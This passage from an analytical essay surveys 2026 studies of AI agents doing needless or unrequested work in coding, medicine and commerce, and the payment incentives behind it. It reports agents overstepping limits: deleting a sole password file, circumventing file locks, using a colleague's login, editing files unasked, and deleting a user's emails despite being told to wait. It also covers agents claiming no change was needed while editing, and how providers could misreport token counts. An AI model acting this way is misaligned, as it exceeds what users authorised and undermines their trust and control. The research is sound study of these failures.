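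The extra permission does less harm than the rise in incorrect abstention suggests, because agents hardly ever fixed the badly repaired programs even without it. It led to two or three fewer successful repairs per hundred of those programs, which is within the margin of error, and prevented 16 to 28 needless edits per hundred properly repaired ones. Agents also fixed ordinary bugs, which nobody had tried to repair, about as often with the permission as without it. The permission is probably worth using in a project with many stale bug reports. A project with mostly botched repairs needs a different remedy, since agents did badly on those under either instruction.

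Gloaguen and colleagues attribute unnecessary edits to a shortage of training tasks that need no change. This fits the finding that agents edit less once they learn that changing nothing can count as success. But the instruction "then fix the issue" assumes that an issue exists, and a model trained to follow instructions may edit because it thinks the user wants an edit. The agent would then be more like a doctor who gives in to a patient's demand for a scan than a surgeon who is too fond of operating. Training would be responsible in both cases, but developers would need to teach agents to question the request if the cause is obedience, and to recognise tasks that need no change if the cause is a shortage of such tasks in training.

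FixedBench did not involve any training, so it can't show whether training only on unfixed bugs makes models more likely to edit working code. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same bugs, add some already-fixed bugs to the training of only one copy, and compare how often each edits working code.

### How much of a repair was necessary

An agent that is right to make a repair can still change more code than necessary. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) at Microsoft examined 7,660 successful patches (sets of code changes) by 18 models. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the block was unneeded.

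The researchers illustrate the method with a function that reads dates and crashes when it gets an empty one. An agent's patch has four blocks: a check of the input's type, the fix, a renamed variable and a line that logs debugging information. The tests fail only when the researchers remove the fix, so only one of the four blocks was needed.

On SWE-bench Verified, the collection of bugs that FixedBench also draws from, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers who originally fixed the bugs. Most of the extra edits were tests and documentation, which reviewers may welcome. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches. Eleven models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. On a second set of longer tasks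 in five programming languages, about 20% of the agents' blocks and 21% of the developers' were unneeded.

The agents lose this advantage under a stricter check. Tests don't cover everything a program does, so a block can be useful even if the tests pass without it. Suppose an agent adds a block that rejects negative numbers, and no test tries one. Goel and colleagues had a language model write small programs to try such inputs on three versions of the code: the agent's full patch, the patch without the block, and the developers' patch. The block now counts as needed if the developers' version also rejects negative numbers, and otherwise still counts as unneeded.

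This check reclassified 84% of the developers' apparently unneeded blocks as needed, but only 35% of the agents'. The unneeded share fell to 3% for developers and 7.5% for agents, which turned the agents' lead of 2.3 percentage points into a deficit of 4.5. The check favoured the developers because it compares their blocks with their own patch, so any block that has any effect will match. When Goel and colleagues counted every block that changed the program's behaviour as needed, the agents were slightly ahead again.

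The reversal therefore depends on what counts as excess. Few of the agents' extra blocks did nothing, but about 45% of those the tests didn't require made the program do something the developers' version doesn't. An owner might see such a change as a bonus or a new risk. Goel and colleagues have not yet asked human reviewers which blocks they would remove.

Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code as part of the fix. Less than 4% was left over from debugging, so tidying up afterwards would remove little. When the researchers asked models to justify every block of their own patches and drop those they couldn't justify, the models found only about a third of the unneeded code. About a third of the blocks they dropped were needed, though dropping them broke fewer than 2% of the patches.

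FixedBench and the Microsoft study measure different decisions, so their results don't contradict each other. FixedBench tests whether an agent can tell if it should act at all, while Goel and colleagues at Microsoft measure how much it does once action is justified. They included only patches that solved a real problem, so an agent could rewrite any number of working programs without affecting its score. If 20 of 100 bug reports were out of date, an agent would make needless changes for 7 to 13 of those 20 at the rates in FixedBench, and the Microsoft method would count none of these changes.

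The models differ too, since Goel and colleagues included newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which may be better than their predecessors at recognising that a bug has already been fixed.

### Going beyond the request

Agents can also do a necessary job and then something nobody asked for. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding tools they tried deleted the password file.

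Each scenario has a safe way to finish the job and a list of forbidden actions that a program can detect. The table shows how often agents took at least one forbidden action, for the three models that ran in all four tools.

| Coding tool | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
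| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The choice of tool affected how often agents overstepped more than the choice of model did. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which stops to ask the user before continuing. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the other tools, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. Deployers can therefore reduce this kind of needless action without retraining the model, but users will be interrupted more often.

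Qu and colleagues also ran 76 of their scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. In Claude Code, removing the paragraph raised the rate from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6. A test that spells out the limits may therefore make an agent look more careful than it would be with an ordinary request. The effect was much smaller in the main set, where other features of the scenarios also varied, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. A person who checked 50 runs found that about a quarter of those the detection program had flagged were harmless, nearly all of them in one type of scenario.

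*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tried to make such tests more realistic, because models sometimes recognise an artificial test and behave differently. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model continue it in the user's role. A judge model rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals and more realistic than sessions invented from scratch. They ran three scenarios with three models, for 900 audits in all.

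In the scenario closest to diagnosis and treatment, the user only asks questions, such as why a piece of code is slow. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a certain design and whether that might create duplicate tasks. The model agreed with the criticism and changed three files without being asked.

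These counts include harmless edits. A human reviewer checked ten of the audits and disagreed with the judge on three, because in those the agent had changed only comments or documents. Allowing for how Lim and Neo picked the ten, the reviewer would have accepted only about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts.

In another scenario, the agent needed to change a file that somebody had locked. All three models tried to get around the lock in at least 87 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they took it for a fault. When the project's written instructions forbade this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did it, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. The remaining scenario tempted agents to use a colleague's login, which they did in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.

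### When the user keeps asking

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding agents respond to repeated requests to change code that is already in good shape. A simulated user asked each agent ten times in a row to refactor small Java programs, 60 in all, which means to improve their structure without changing what they do. The user never said what to change or why. Code quality improved mostly in the first round, so a sensible agent would have stopped after one pass at most.

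Across five models, agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. On the 50 shortest programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit in about the third round on average and Sonnet 4.6 in about the fifth, while the three GPT models usually kept editing until near the end. Before first stopping, the models changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the original program had. They added far more functions and classes than they removed, and sometimes deleted code they had added a few rounds earlier.

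Opus 4.8 stopped earliest but later resumed making changes. Its edits after the first refusal totaled nearly seven times the length of the original program, more than any other model's. More reasoning did not help here either. In a side test, GPT-5.5 undid and redid more of its own work at higher reasoning settings.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited the code in the same round in which they said it needed no change. Opus 4.8 did so in 72% of such rounds on the larger programs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an automated search for key phrases identified those statements. The agent changed nothing in only 72% of the rounds the search flagged. The other rounds, about 170, are the supposed contradictions, and they include any in which the search misread a phrase.

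The user in this experiment explicitly asked for every round of editing, so the results are clearer evidence of compliance than of a preference for action. The remedy might be for the agent to ask what the user hopes to achieve. The agents asked for a concrete goal in about 60% of the rounds without edits.

No model was restrained in all of these tests. Sonnet 4.6 was among the best at leaving fixed bugs alone but had the highest rate of forbidden actions when run in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Terra seldom edited files in response to a question but got around locked files more often than the other two models. Skill at repair did not guarantee restraint. In the Microsoft study, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench problems, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks of code per problem, while Sonnet 5 left 0.34. On the longer tasks, the models that solved more problems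 tended to leave more unneeded code.

### Medical advice

Tests of medical AI measure only recommendations, because the models don't treat anyone. These tests also lack a check as good as rerunning a program, so researchers usually compare the model's advice with doctors' advice. If the doctors recommend too much, a model that copies them will look correct.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked five models whether patients in written cases could look after themselves at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The correct answers were those chosen by a majority of three physicians. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than individual physicians did. The comparison is somewhat biased in the physicians' favor, since each one's vote helped decide the correct answer.

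Small changes in wording also made the models less accurate. The researchers changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient sound more emotional or less certain, for example by adding the word "really". In cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of two smaller models fell by 13 to 14 points.

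All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. Their tendency matches earlier findings on GPT-4, which often overestimated the need to admit patients to hospital, according to *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation*. The tendency doesn't apply consistently to newer systems.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested how well a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 judges how urgently patients need care. Across 960 responses, the product did worst on the most and the least urgent cases. It rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and told some patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When family or friends played down the symptoms, it was more likely to change its advice in borderline cases,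 usually towards less urgent care.

A symptom assistant tested in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* also recommended too little care more often than too much. It recommended overly urgent care in 40 of the 364 cases where that was possible (11.0%), within the 30% limit the researchers had set. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%) and 56 of 305 less urgent ones (18.4%), exceeding their limits of 5% and 15%.

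Such uneven limits are reasonable. If missing an emergency does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, the assistant should send in anyone with more than a 5% chance of having one. Most patients just above that threshold will not have an emergency, so counting unnecessary visits overstates how much of the advice was bad.

*IatroBench* (2026) tested six models for harm from advice they fail to give. All six scored worse for harmful omissions than for harmful recommendations. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for recommendations. The scenarios focus on omission, so they can't show which error is more common in ordinary use, but the results are evidence against a general bias towards intervention. An Anthropic Opus model did the scoring, and the Opus model among the six had the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models warrants some caution.

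*First, do NOHARM* (2025) provides a fairer measure by counting both kinds of harm in the same cases. It has 100 clinical cases in which 29 physicians rated the benefit or harm of each possible action. It also calculates the harm of doing nothing, so researchers can see whether a model's advice is better than no advice.

In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), models come closer to working as agents because they order tests one at a time for real emergency patients with chest pain. Physicians who worked through the same cases had higher costs than any of the models. The researchers attribute this to defensive medicine in China, where doctors tend to order extra tests before committing to a diagnosis. The models often ordered too few tests. When they missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at about one of the three available results for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage.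 Several models also kept ordering the same unavailable test until they ran out of turns.

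## How deployed AI agents are paid and what has been observed in use

Unlike the agents in these tests, companies that run agents for customers have something to sell, and how they charge determines which mistakes are profitable.

| How the company charges | Example | What brings in more money | Error it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token, a small piece of text | Access to most commercial AI models | Longer answers and more steps | Overtreatment |
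| Per completed task | Renewing a prescription | Finding more tasks to complete | Needless tasks, each done quickly |
| Subscription | Treating acne through an app | Keeping customers while doing little for each | Undertreatment, or treatment that never ends |
| Commission | A shopping assistant that earns from sales | Selling whatever pays most | Overtreatment and unsuitable products |
| Share of savings | Reviewing claims for medical care | Refusing more claims | Undertreatment |

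A company paid per task earns nothing extra for more work on the same task, so it has a reason to finish quickly. But it also earns nothing if its agent finds that there is no task to do. If Microsoft charged for each incident its server agent resolved, it would earn as much for restarting a healthy server as for restarting a failing one. Microsoft actually charges a fixed fee plus a variable one for text, which combines a subscription with billing by the token.

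### Billing by the token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows how a provider that charges by the token could use this to overcharge customers. Suppose a model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer gets the same word either way and can't see which tokens the model generated. Misreporting the tokens doesn't raise the provider's computing cost, so the extra revenue is profit.

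Competition could make this worse. A dishonest provider could advertise a price 20% below a rival's and report 25% more tokens. It would collect the same amount for each answer and win the customers who compare advertised prices.

One remedy is to make providers publish the probability that the model gave each token. Providers often restrict a model to its most likely tokens, such as the smallest set with a combined probability of at least 95%. A customer could then challenge any reported token outside that set. Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest way to split the text into tokens that would pass this check is NP-hard, so a dishonest provider can't expect a fast method that always finds it.

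A provider can profit without finding the longest split. The researchers' method splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it isn't. In a test on a small Llama model with 600 real prompts, it raised the bill by up to 11.2% when the model sampled from the top 99% of the probability, 1.8% at 95% and 0.28% at 90%. The method was profitable only at settings that make the model's wording unusually varied, such as those people use for creative writing. The experiment shows that a provider could cheat this way, but it is not evidence that any provider does.

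Charging by the character removes the incentive, because "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it into tokens. Velasco and colleagues prove that if the bill is a sum of prices for individual tokens, only prices based on characters do this. However, the provider's costs still depend on tokens. Suppose it charges $10 per million tokens, and its tokens average four characters. A price of $2.50 per million characters would bring in the same revenue. But a text averaging two characters per token would bring in $5 per million tokens, which might not cover the cost of generating it.

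Another option is to keep charging by the token and audit the counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a method in which an independent auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text, and subtracts this from the number reported. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by 1 plus a small fraction of the difference. If the provider is honest, the differences average zero and the score tends not to grow. If the provider adds two tokens to every answer and the fraction is 0.05, the score grows by about 10% each time and passes 20, the threshold for an accusation, after 32 answers.

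In the researchers' tests, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers while keeping the chance of accusing an honest one below 5%. However, the auditor needs the model's token probabilities. These are available for models with downloadable weights, but the owner of a private model would have to agree to share them or be forced to.

Both remedies address overcharging but not needless work. If a model writes ten paragraphs where one would do, the customer pays for overtreatment even though the token count is accurate. The longer answer still costs more under a price per character, and the provider still passes the audit. An accurate bill would likewise include the unneeded code that Goel and colleagues found in agents' patches.

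### AI prescriptions in Utah

Who gets paid for what is clearest in medicine, because Utah publishes its agreements with companies that let AI prescribe. In January 2026 the state launched a pilot with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The pilot covers 190 medicines, according to Gizmodo's *Utah Becomes First State to Let AI Prescribe Medication*. The patient photographs the label or bottle. The software compares it with pharmacy records, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the software may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

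Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and sends the order to a Utah pharmacy of the patient's choice, where the patient pays for the drug. As in South Korea after 2000, one party prescribes the drug and another sells it. The fee gives Doctronic no reason to prefer an expensive medicine to a cheap one, but it may give the company a reason to approve renewals if patients pay only for approved ones.

Doctronic also sells video visits with doctors for $39. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, so a renewal today may lead to a visit later. A refusal might also lead to a visit, which would earn the company more than an approval. The $4 fee could therefore encourage approvals while the $39 fee could encourage refusals, and it isn't obvious which incentive would be stronger.

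More renewals would not necessarily mean more waste, because a renewal is overtreatment only if the patient no longer needs the drug. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic argues that patients often go without medicine they need because renewing it is a nuisance, and cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed costs between $100 billion and $300 billion a year.

The proposal also cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The AI and the clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81% of cases, so in at least 18% they agreed on the treatment but not the diagnosis. Either the treatment often didn't depend on the diagnosis, or the standard for counting a match was loose.

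In October 2026, Utah gave a second company, Nolla Health, broader authority. Nolla's AI can issue new prescriptions for acne, so it decides whether to start treatment. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), an adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and 10 to 15 minutes later receives a treatment plan and, "if appropriate", a prescription.

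Both pilots reduce physician review in stages:

| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each one before the pharmacy receives it | Two physicians independently approve each one, for the first 100 patients |
| 2 | A physician reviews each one soon afterwards | A physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly, for up to 500 patients |
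| 3 | Physicians review a random sample | A physician reviews 10% each month, plus every side effect or case the AI passes on |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious harm to patients and the state's written approval. These are sensible tests of safety, but they do little to show whether patients needed the treatment. An unnecessary acne cream rarely causes serious harm, and a physician who prescribes too readily will agree with an AI that does the same.

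Nolla's pilot subscription starts at a discounted $4.99 a month. The service that Nolla Health (2025) launched a year earlier cost $59 a month and made Nolla a fully integrated agent. It combined diagnosis, treatment, prescriptions and follow-up. It also shipped the medicine to the patient's door, according to the company's App Store description, which Appfelstrudel's *Nolla Acne* reproduces.

The incentive in the pilot depends on who pays for the drug. If the subscription covers it, every prescription costs Nolla money, as it did the South African doctors who charged a flat fee. If Nolla sells the drug separately, it may earn a markup. Either way, a customer who hears that her skin needs no treatment has little reason to keep subscribing. The incentive therefore affects decisions to start and stop treatment more than the amount prescribed in between.

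The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm its AI causes. In theory, liability prevents undertreatment but does little about harmless overtreatment. The agreement also lets Nolla advertise products to patients using the AI, as long as it labels the advertisements and discloses any business ties. A similar label made little difference to the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment.

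On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot and warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to patients. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal at that point. They added that the state has no interest in any company's finances, but this doesn't address the company's own financial incentive, which is more worrying.

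The incentive would matter more if the pilot expanded. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that they hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. Chinese doctors prescribed antibiotics less often when they could not profit from the sale.

Amazon leaves the treatment decision to a human but sells more of the care that follows. A patient first answers questions from Amazon's Health AI, then a clinician at Amazon One Medical, the company's medical practice, decides on treatment. The patient can buy any medicine from Amazon Pharmacy or elsewhere. Patients who pay per visit owe Amazon One Medical nothing if the clinician can't diagnose or treat the problem and recommends care in person. This is fair to the patient, but Amazon loses the fee when its clinician refers someone elsewhere. Amazon still earns the fee if the clinician finds that the patient needs no treatment,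 because that counts as a diagnosis, so the rule mainly rewards Amazon for keeping patients instead of referring them.

### Cheap services under old fees

Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, worries more about the fees insurers pay than about what patients pay. In an interview with Shryock (2026), *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down*, she says insurers generally base a fee on the time and effort a clinician needs. Software needs very little of either, so a provider can bill for the same service many times at almost no cost.

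Suppose an insurer pays a clinic $40 for a check that takes $35 of a nurse's time, so the clinic earns $5. If software does the check for $1 and the fee stays the same, the clinic earns $39, which makes the gain from an unnecessary check nearly eight times as large.

An AI service also lacks the time constraint that helps keep a busy mechanic honest, because it can do needless checks without giving up necessary ones.

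Pearson says this is already happening in remote patient monitoring, where patients upload readings such as blood pressure from home and doctors bill for reviewing them, often with AI's help. She gives no figures in the interview, and a rise in billing could include useful monitoring that patients previously went without. She also says that "technology doesn't need a living wage", and an insurer can remedy the problem by cutting the fee once the work becomes cheap.

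Gizmodo reports that Doctronic's $4 charge is temporary, and that insurance will eventually cover renewals or patients will pay an annual fee. An annual fee would remove Doctronic's gain from each extra renewal. Insurance would keep that gain and give patients less reason to question a renewal. The Austrian computer shops similarly charged more when an insurer was paying.

Medicare is trying another approach in its ACCESS model, which Shryock's interview also covers. It pays technology companies directly for managing chronic illness if their patients reach set health outcomes. This gives companies less reason to add services that don't help patients, but they could still profit by enrolling people who would have reached the targets anyway.

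### Companies that earn by refusing care

Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model creates the opposite incentive. It began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2031 in six states. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists them as Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a private company uses AI and similar technology to help review services that are prone to fraud or misuse. These include skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that spending on skin substitutes ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma.

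A doctor in these states can request approval before providing the service or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it (CMS, 2025). If a claim fails the review, CMS pays the company a percentage of what Medicare would have paid, after a discount and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. At an illustrative rate of 10%, the company would earn $1,000 for refusing a $10,000 claim and nothing for approving it. The *CMS Payment Model Navigator* calls this a departure from laws that generally restrict paying reviewers according to their decisions.

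WISeR separates diagnosis from treatment in that the reviewing company provides no care, but the company still has a financial stake in its decisions. Paying it a percentage also makes expensive claims the most profitable to refuse, just as China's percentage markup made expensive drugs the most profitable to prescribe.

The accuracy adjustment is meant to counter this incentive, but it has to be large enough. Suppose a company correctly refuses 1,000 claims and earns $100 on each, for a total of $100,000. Wrongly refusing another 50 would add $5,000. To cancel that gain, the adjustment would have to cut the company's total pay by nearly 5%, and it could do so only if somebody discovered the errors, which may not happen when patients give up after a refusal.

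To test whether the companies refuse too much, independent doctors could review a random sample of both refusals and approvals without knowing the company's decision. A high refusal rate would be weaker evidence, because Medicare chose these services on the suspicion that many are wasteful.

### Shopping agents and a deleted inbox

Outside medicine, most of the evidence concerns incentives and individual incidents. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a legal duty of loyalty for companies that build or run agents. Their main example is Amazon. In April 2025 the company introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 it made this agent part of "Alexa for Shopping", which also recommends products based on the shopper's history and preferences.

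Amazon gains if shoppers stay in its app, because it can then collect data on purchases from competitors and might steer shoppers towards its advertisers. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that shoppers aren't told how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. Amazon therefore has a motive and an opportunity to steer shoppers, and the e-book experiment shows that models will do so when a seller instructs them to. Neither source shows that Amazon has given such an instruction.

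Shopping is only partly comparable to surgery or repair. A shopper who asks for running shoes has already decided she needs them, so a biased agent can sell her the wrong pair but has not persuaded her to buy shoes. The comparison is closer when an agent suggests purchases the shopper did not request.

One reported incident, in February 2026, involved no sale. A security researcher at Meta AI had told her agent, which ran on the open-source software OpenClaw, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. By her account, which Genasci Smith and colleagues cite, the agent deleted emails from her inbox anyway.

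Nobody earned anything from those deletions, so a seller's revenue probably didn't cause them. The agent may have lost track of the instruction during a long task, or training may have taught it to finish jobs rather than stop halfway. The outcome alone doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show that the agent chose badly, since the emails may all have been junk. The agent failed by acting without permission, as the overeager coding agents did in Qu and colleagues' tests.

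This case shows that telling an agent to recommend and not act doesn't reliably stop it from acting if it still has the power to delete. We can't estimate from it how often agents ignore such instructions, because people post about a lost inbox but not about the many times an agent waited as told.

### What nobody has measured yet

None of the studies described so far measures demand induced by an AI agent in ordinary use. The market experiments gave models a seller's incentive, but only in a game. The coding tests found unnecessary work, but no seller gained from it. In Utah, companies earn money from real patients, but approval counts and agreement with physicians don't show what a well-informed patient would have chosen.

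Utah could come fairly close to finding out whether a per-renewal fee leads an AI to approve more renewals. Doctronic must send the state monthly counts of the renewals its AI accepts and denies, and how often physicians agree with each kind of decision. If physicians disagree with many acceptances but few denials, the AI approves too readily. These reports would not show why, but a switch from $4 per renewal to an annual fee might help explain it. If the AI then approved fewer requests from similar patients, the fee change would be the most likely reason, provided Doctronic had not also changed the model or its instructions. A switch to insurance would be harder to interpret because free renewals would attract different patients.

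Undercover tests would also be much easier than they were with the Swiss dentists. With the consent of the company and the state, researchers could submit the same face scans to an acne app hundreds of times and count the prescriptions. Some of the scans would be of people whom independent dermatologists had judged to need no treatment.

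## Which separations could work for AI agents

Companies that use AI agents can separate diagnosis from treatment without waiting for such tests, and usually at a lower cost than a hospital could. A second model can read a complete copy of the logs, code and test results minutes after the first, whereas a second doctor has to see the patient again. The lower cost makes separation worthwhile more often.

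*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) benchmarks AI agents that review code changes. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the known bugs in its five main findings and cost $2.97, the same as about two minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour.

Two things weaken the case for getting a second diagnosis from another AI model. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so the second diagnosis may repeat the error in the first. The same company may also supply both models, in which case it profits from the treatment whichever model recommends it.

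| Design | Cause of needless action it addresses | Main cost | Human precedent | Tried with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Any, if the person really checks | Delay and attention | A patient's consent to surgery | Yes, widely |
| The diagnosing model can't act | Learned tendency, in part | The handover | Doctors who prescribe but don't sell drugs | Partly, at Google |
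| The diagnosing model comes from another vendor | Revenue | A second supplier | Texas's ban on shared ownership of mould firms | For code review, but not for judging need |
| Pay doesn't depend on acting | Revenue | Risk of undertreatment | Salaried obstetricians | On sale, but with no measured effect |
| Second opinion | Error | More computing | A second doctor | Yes, for code |
| Audit of need afterwards | Any, but only after the event | Keeping copies and delaying some repairs | California's grading of emissions stations | Only in benchmarks |
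| Liability or a duty of loyalty | Revenue | Enforcement | Doctors' and lawyers' duties to clients | Liability in Utah's acne pilot; loyalty only proposed |

### Approval by a person

A person can prevent a needless restart by refusing it, whatever led the agent to propose it, but people seldom refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

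Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace these requests. But a needless action should be even harder to spot than a dangerous one, because the command to restart a server is the same whether the server is healthy or failing.

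Users pay more attention to plans. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for a whole task. Some of these users surely wanted the work done in a different way. Still, asking a person once whether the problem needs fixing seems better than asking fifty times whether a command may run.

Habitual approval also undermines Microsoft's advice to automate the kinds of action a customer consistently approves. If the customer approved needless restarts without checking them, the agent will keep performing them automatically.

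A simple program can't take over this job. The program in *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) checks commands in about 2.5 milliseconds, catching 95.8% of invalid ones and wrongly flagging 10% of valid ones. But it checks only whether a command can run as written, so it can't detect that restarting a healthy server is unnecessary.

### A diagnosing model that can't act

A customer can also take away the agent's power to act on its own. Microsoft lets customers give Azure SRE Agent only "Reader" permission, so the agent can examine a service but needs an administrator's authorisation to restart it. It loses the borrowed permission once the restart is done. This is safer than an instruction to wait, which did not protect the Meta researcher's inbox. But the restriction doesn't change what the agent recommends, and if the administrator authorises everything, it becomes an integrated agent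 again.

A fuller separation uses one model to decide whether to repair and another to do the repair. This helps against a learned tendency to recommend unnecessary repairs only if the diagnosing model doesn't share it. A model that learned to edit code by fixing thousands of real bugs may still diagnose a bug in every report, even if another model would do the repair.

Google tried something close to this in *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), adding two checks to an agent that repairs bugs in the company's code. Before the repair, a small model reads the bug report, but not the code, and estimates the agent's chance of success. If it is below 50%, the agent doesn't try. After the repair, the system runs tests. One model call then describes what a correct fix should do, and another judges the patch against that description.

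The agent made 20 attempts at each of 174 bugs. The table shows how often a patch that passed the checks really fixed its bug.

| Checks | Bugs left | Patches that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Screening before repair | 39 | 21% |
| Screening, then the best-scoring quarter of patches | 25 | 35% |
| Screening, then the best-scoring tenth of patches | 12 | 53% |

Engineers therefore wasted much less time on bad patches, but they also lost good ones. Without checks, the agent fixed 47 of the bugs at least once in its 20 attempts. The reported rates imply that the first check let through only about 17 of those.

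The experiment doesn't show that a separate model can recognise when no repair is needed. All 174 bugs had required a change to the code, and Cambronero and colleagues assume that somebody has established this beforehand. The screening model predicts whether a repair attempt will succeed. It favours reports that describe the problem clearly and say where it is, so a clear report of a bug that had already been fixed would probably pass. The model has no access to the code, so it can't detect that the bug is gone.

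The same study suggests a risk in sharing the first model's records with the second. In one version, the judge read everything the repair agent had written and done, but had no separate description of a correct fix. It approved 64% of the bad patches, compared with 28% in the standard version. Since two things changed at once, the agent's account may not explain the difference, and the gap nearly closed when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring patches. But they suspect that a judge is easier to persuade once it sees a finished patch, just as a surgeon may be easier to persuade after reading a colleague's recommendation before examining the patient. It is probably sensible to give the second model the raw evidence and withhold the first model's conclusions until the second has reached its own.

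Even if the diagnosing model were perfect, the treating model could do more than the diagnosis called for. Unlike a prescription, which specifies a dose, the instruction "repair this bug" doesn't limit how much the treating model changes. The diagnosing model would have to name the files the treating model may change, or a third party would have to check the result.

### Second opinions on code

Reviewing code before it goes live is the most common kind of second opinion among AI agents. In many set-ups, though, the reviewer can also rewrite the code, which makes the reviewer another integrated agent.

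In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 competition problems and reviewed the programs. The reviewer could not run the program and had to return it unchanged if it was correct, or return a better one if it wasn't. The table shows how many programs passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
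|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

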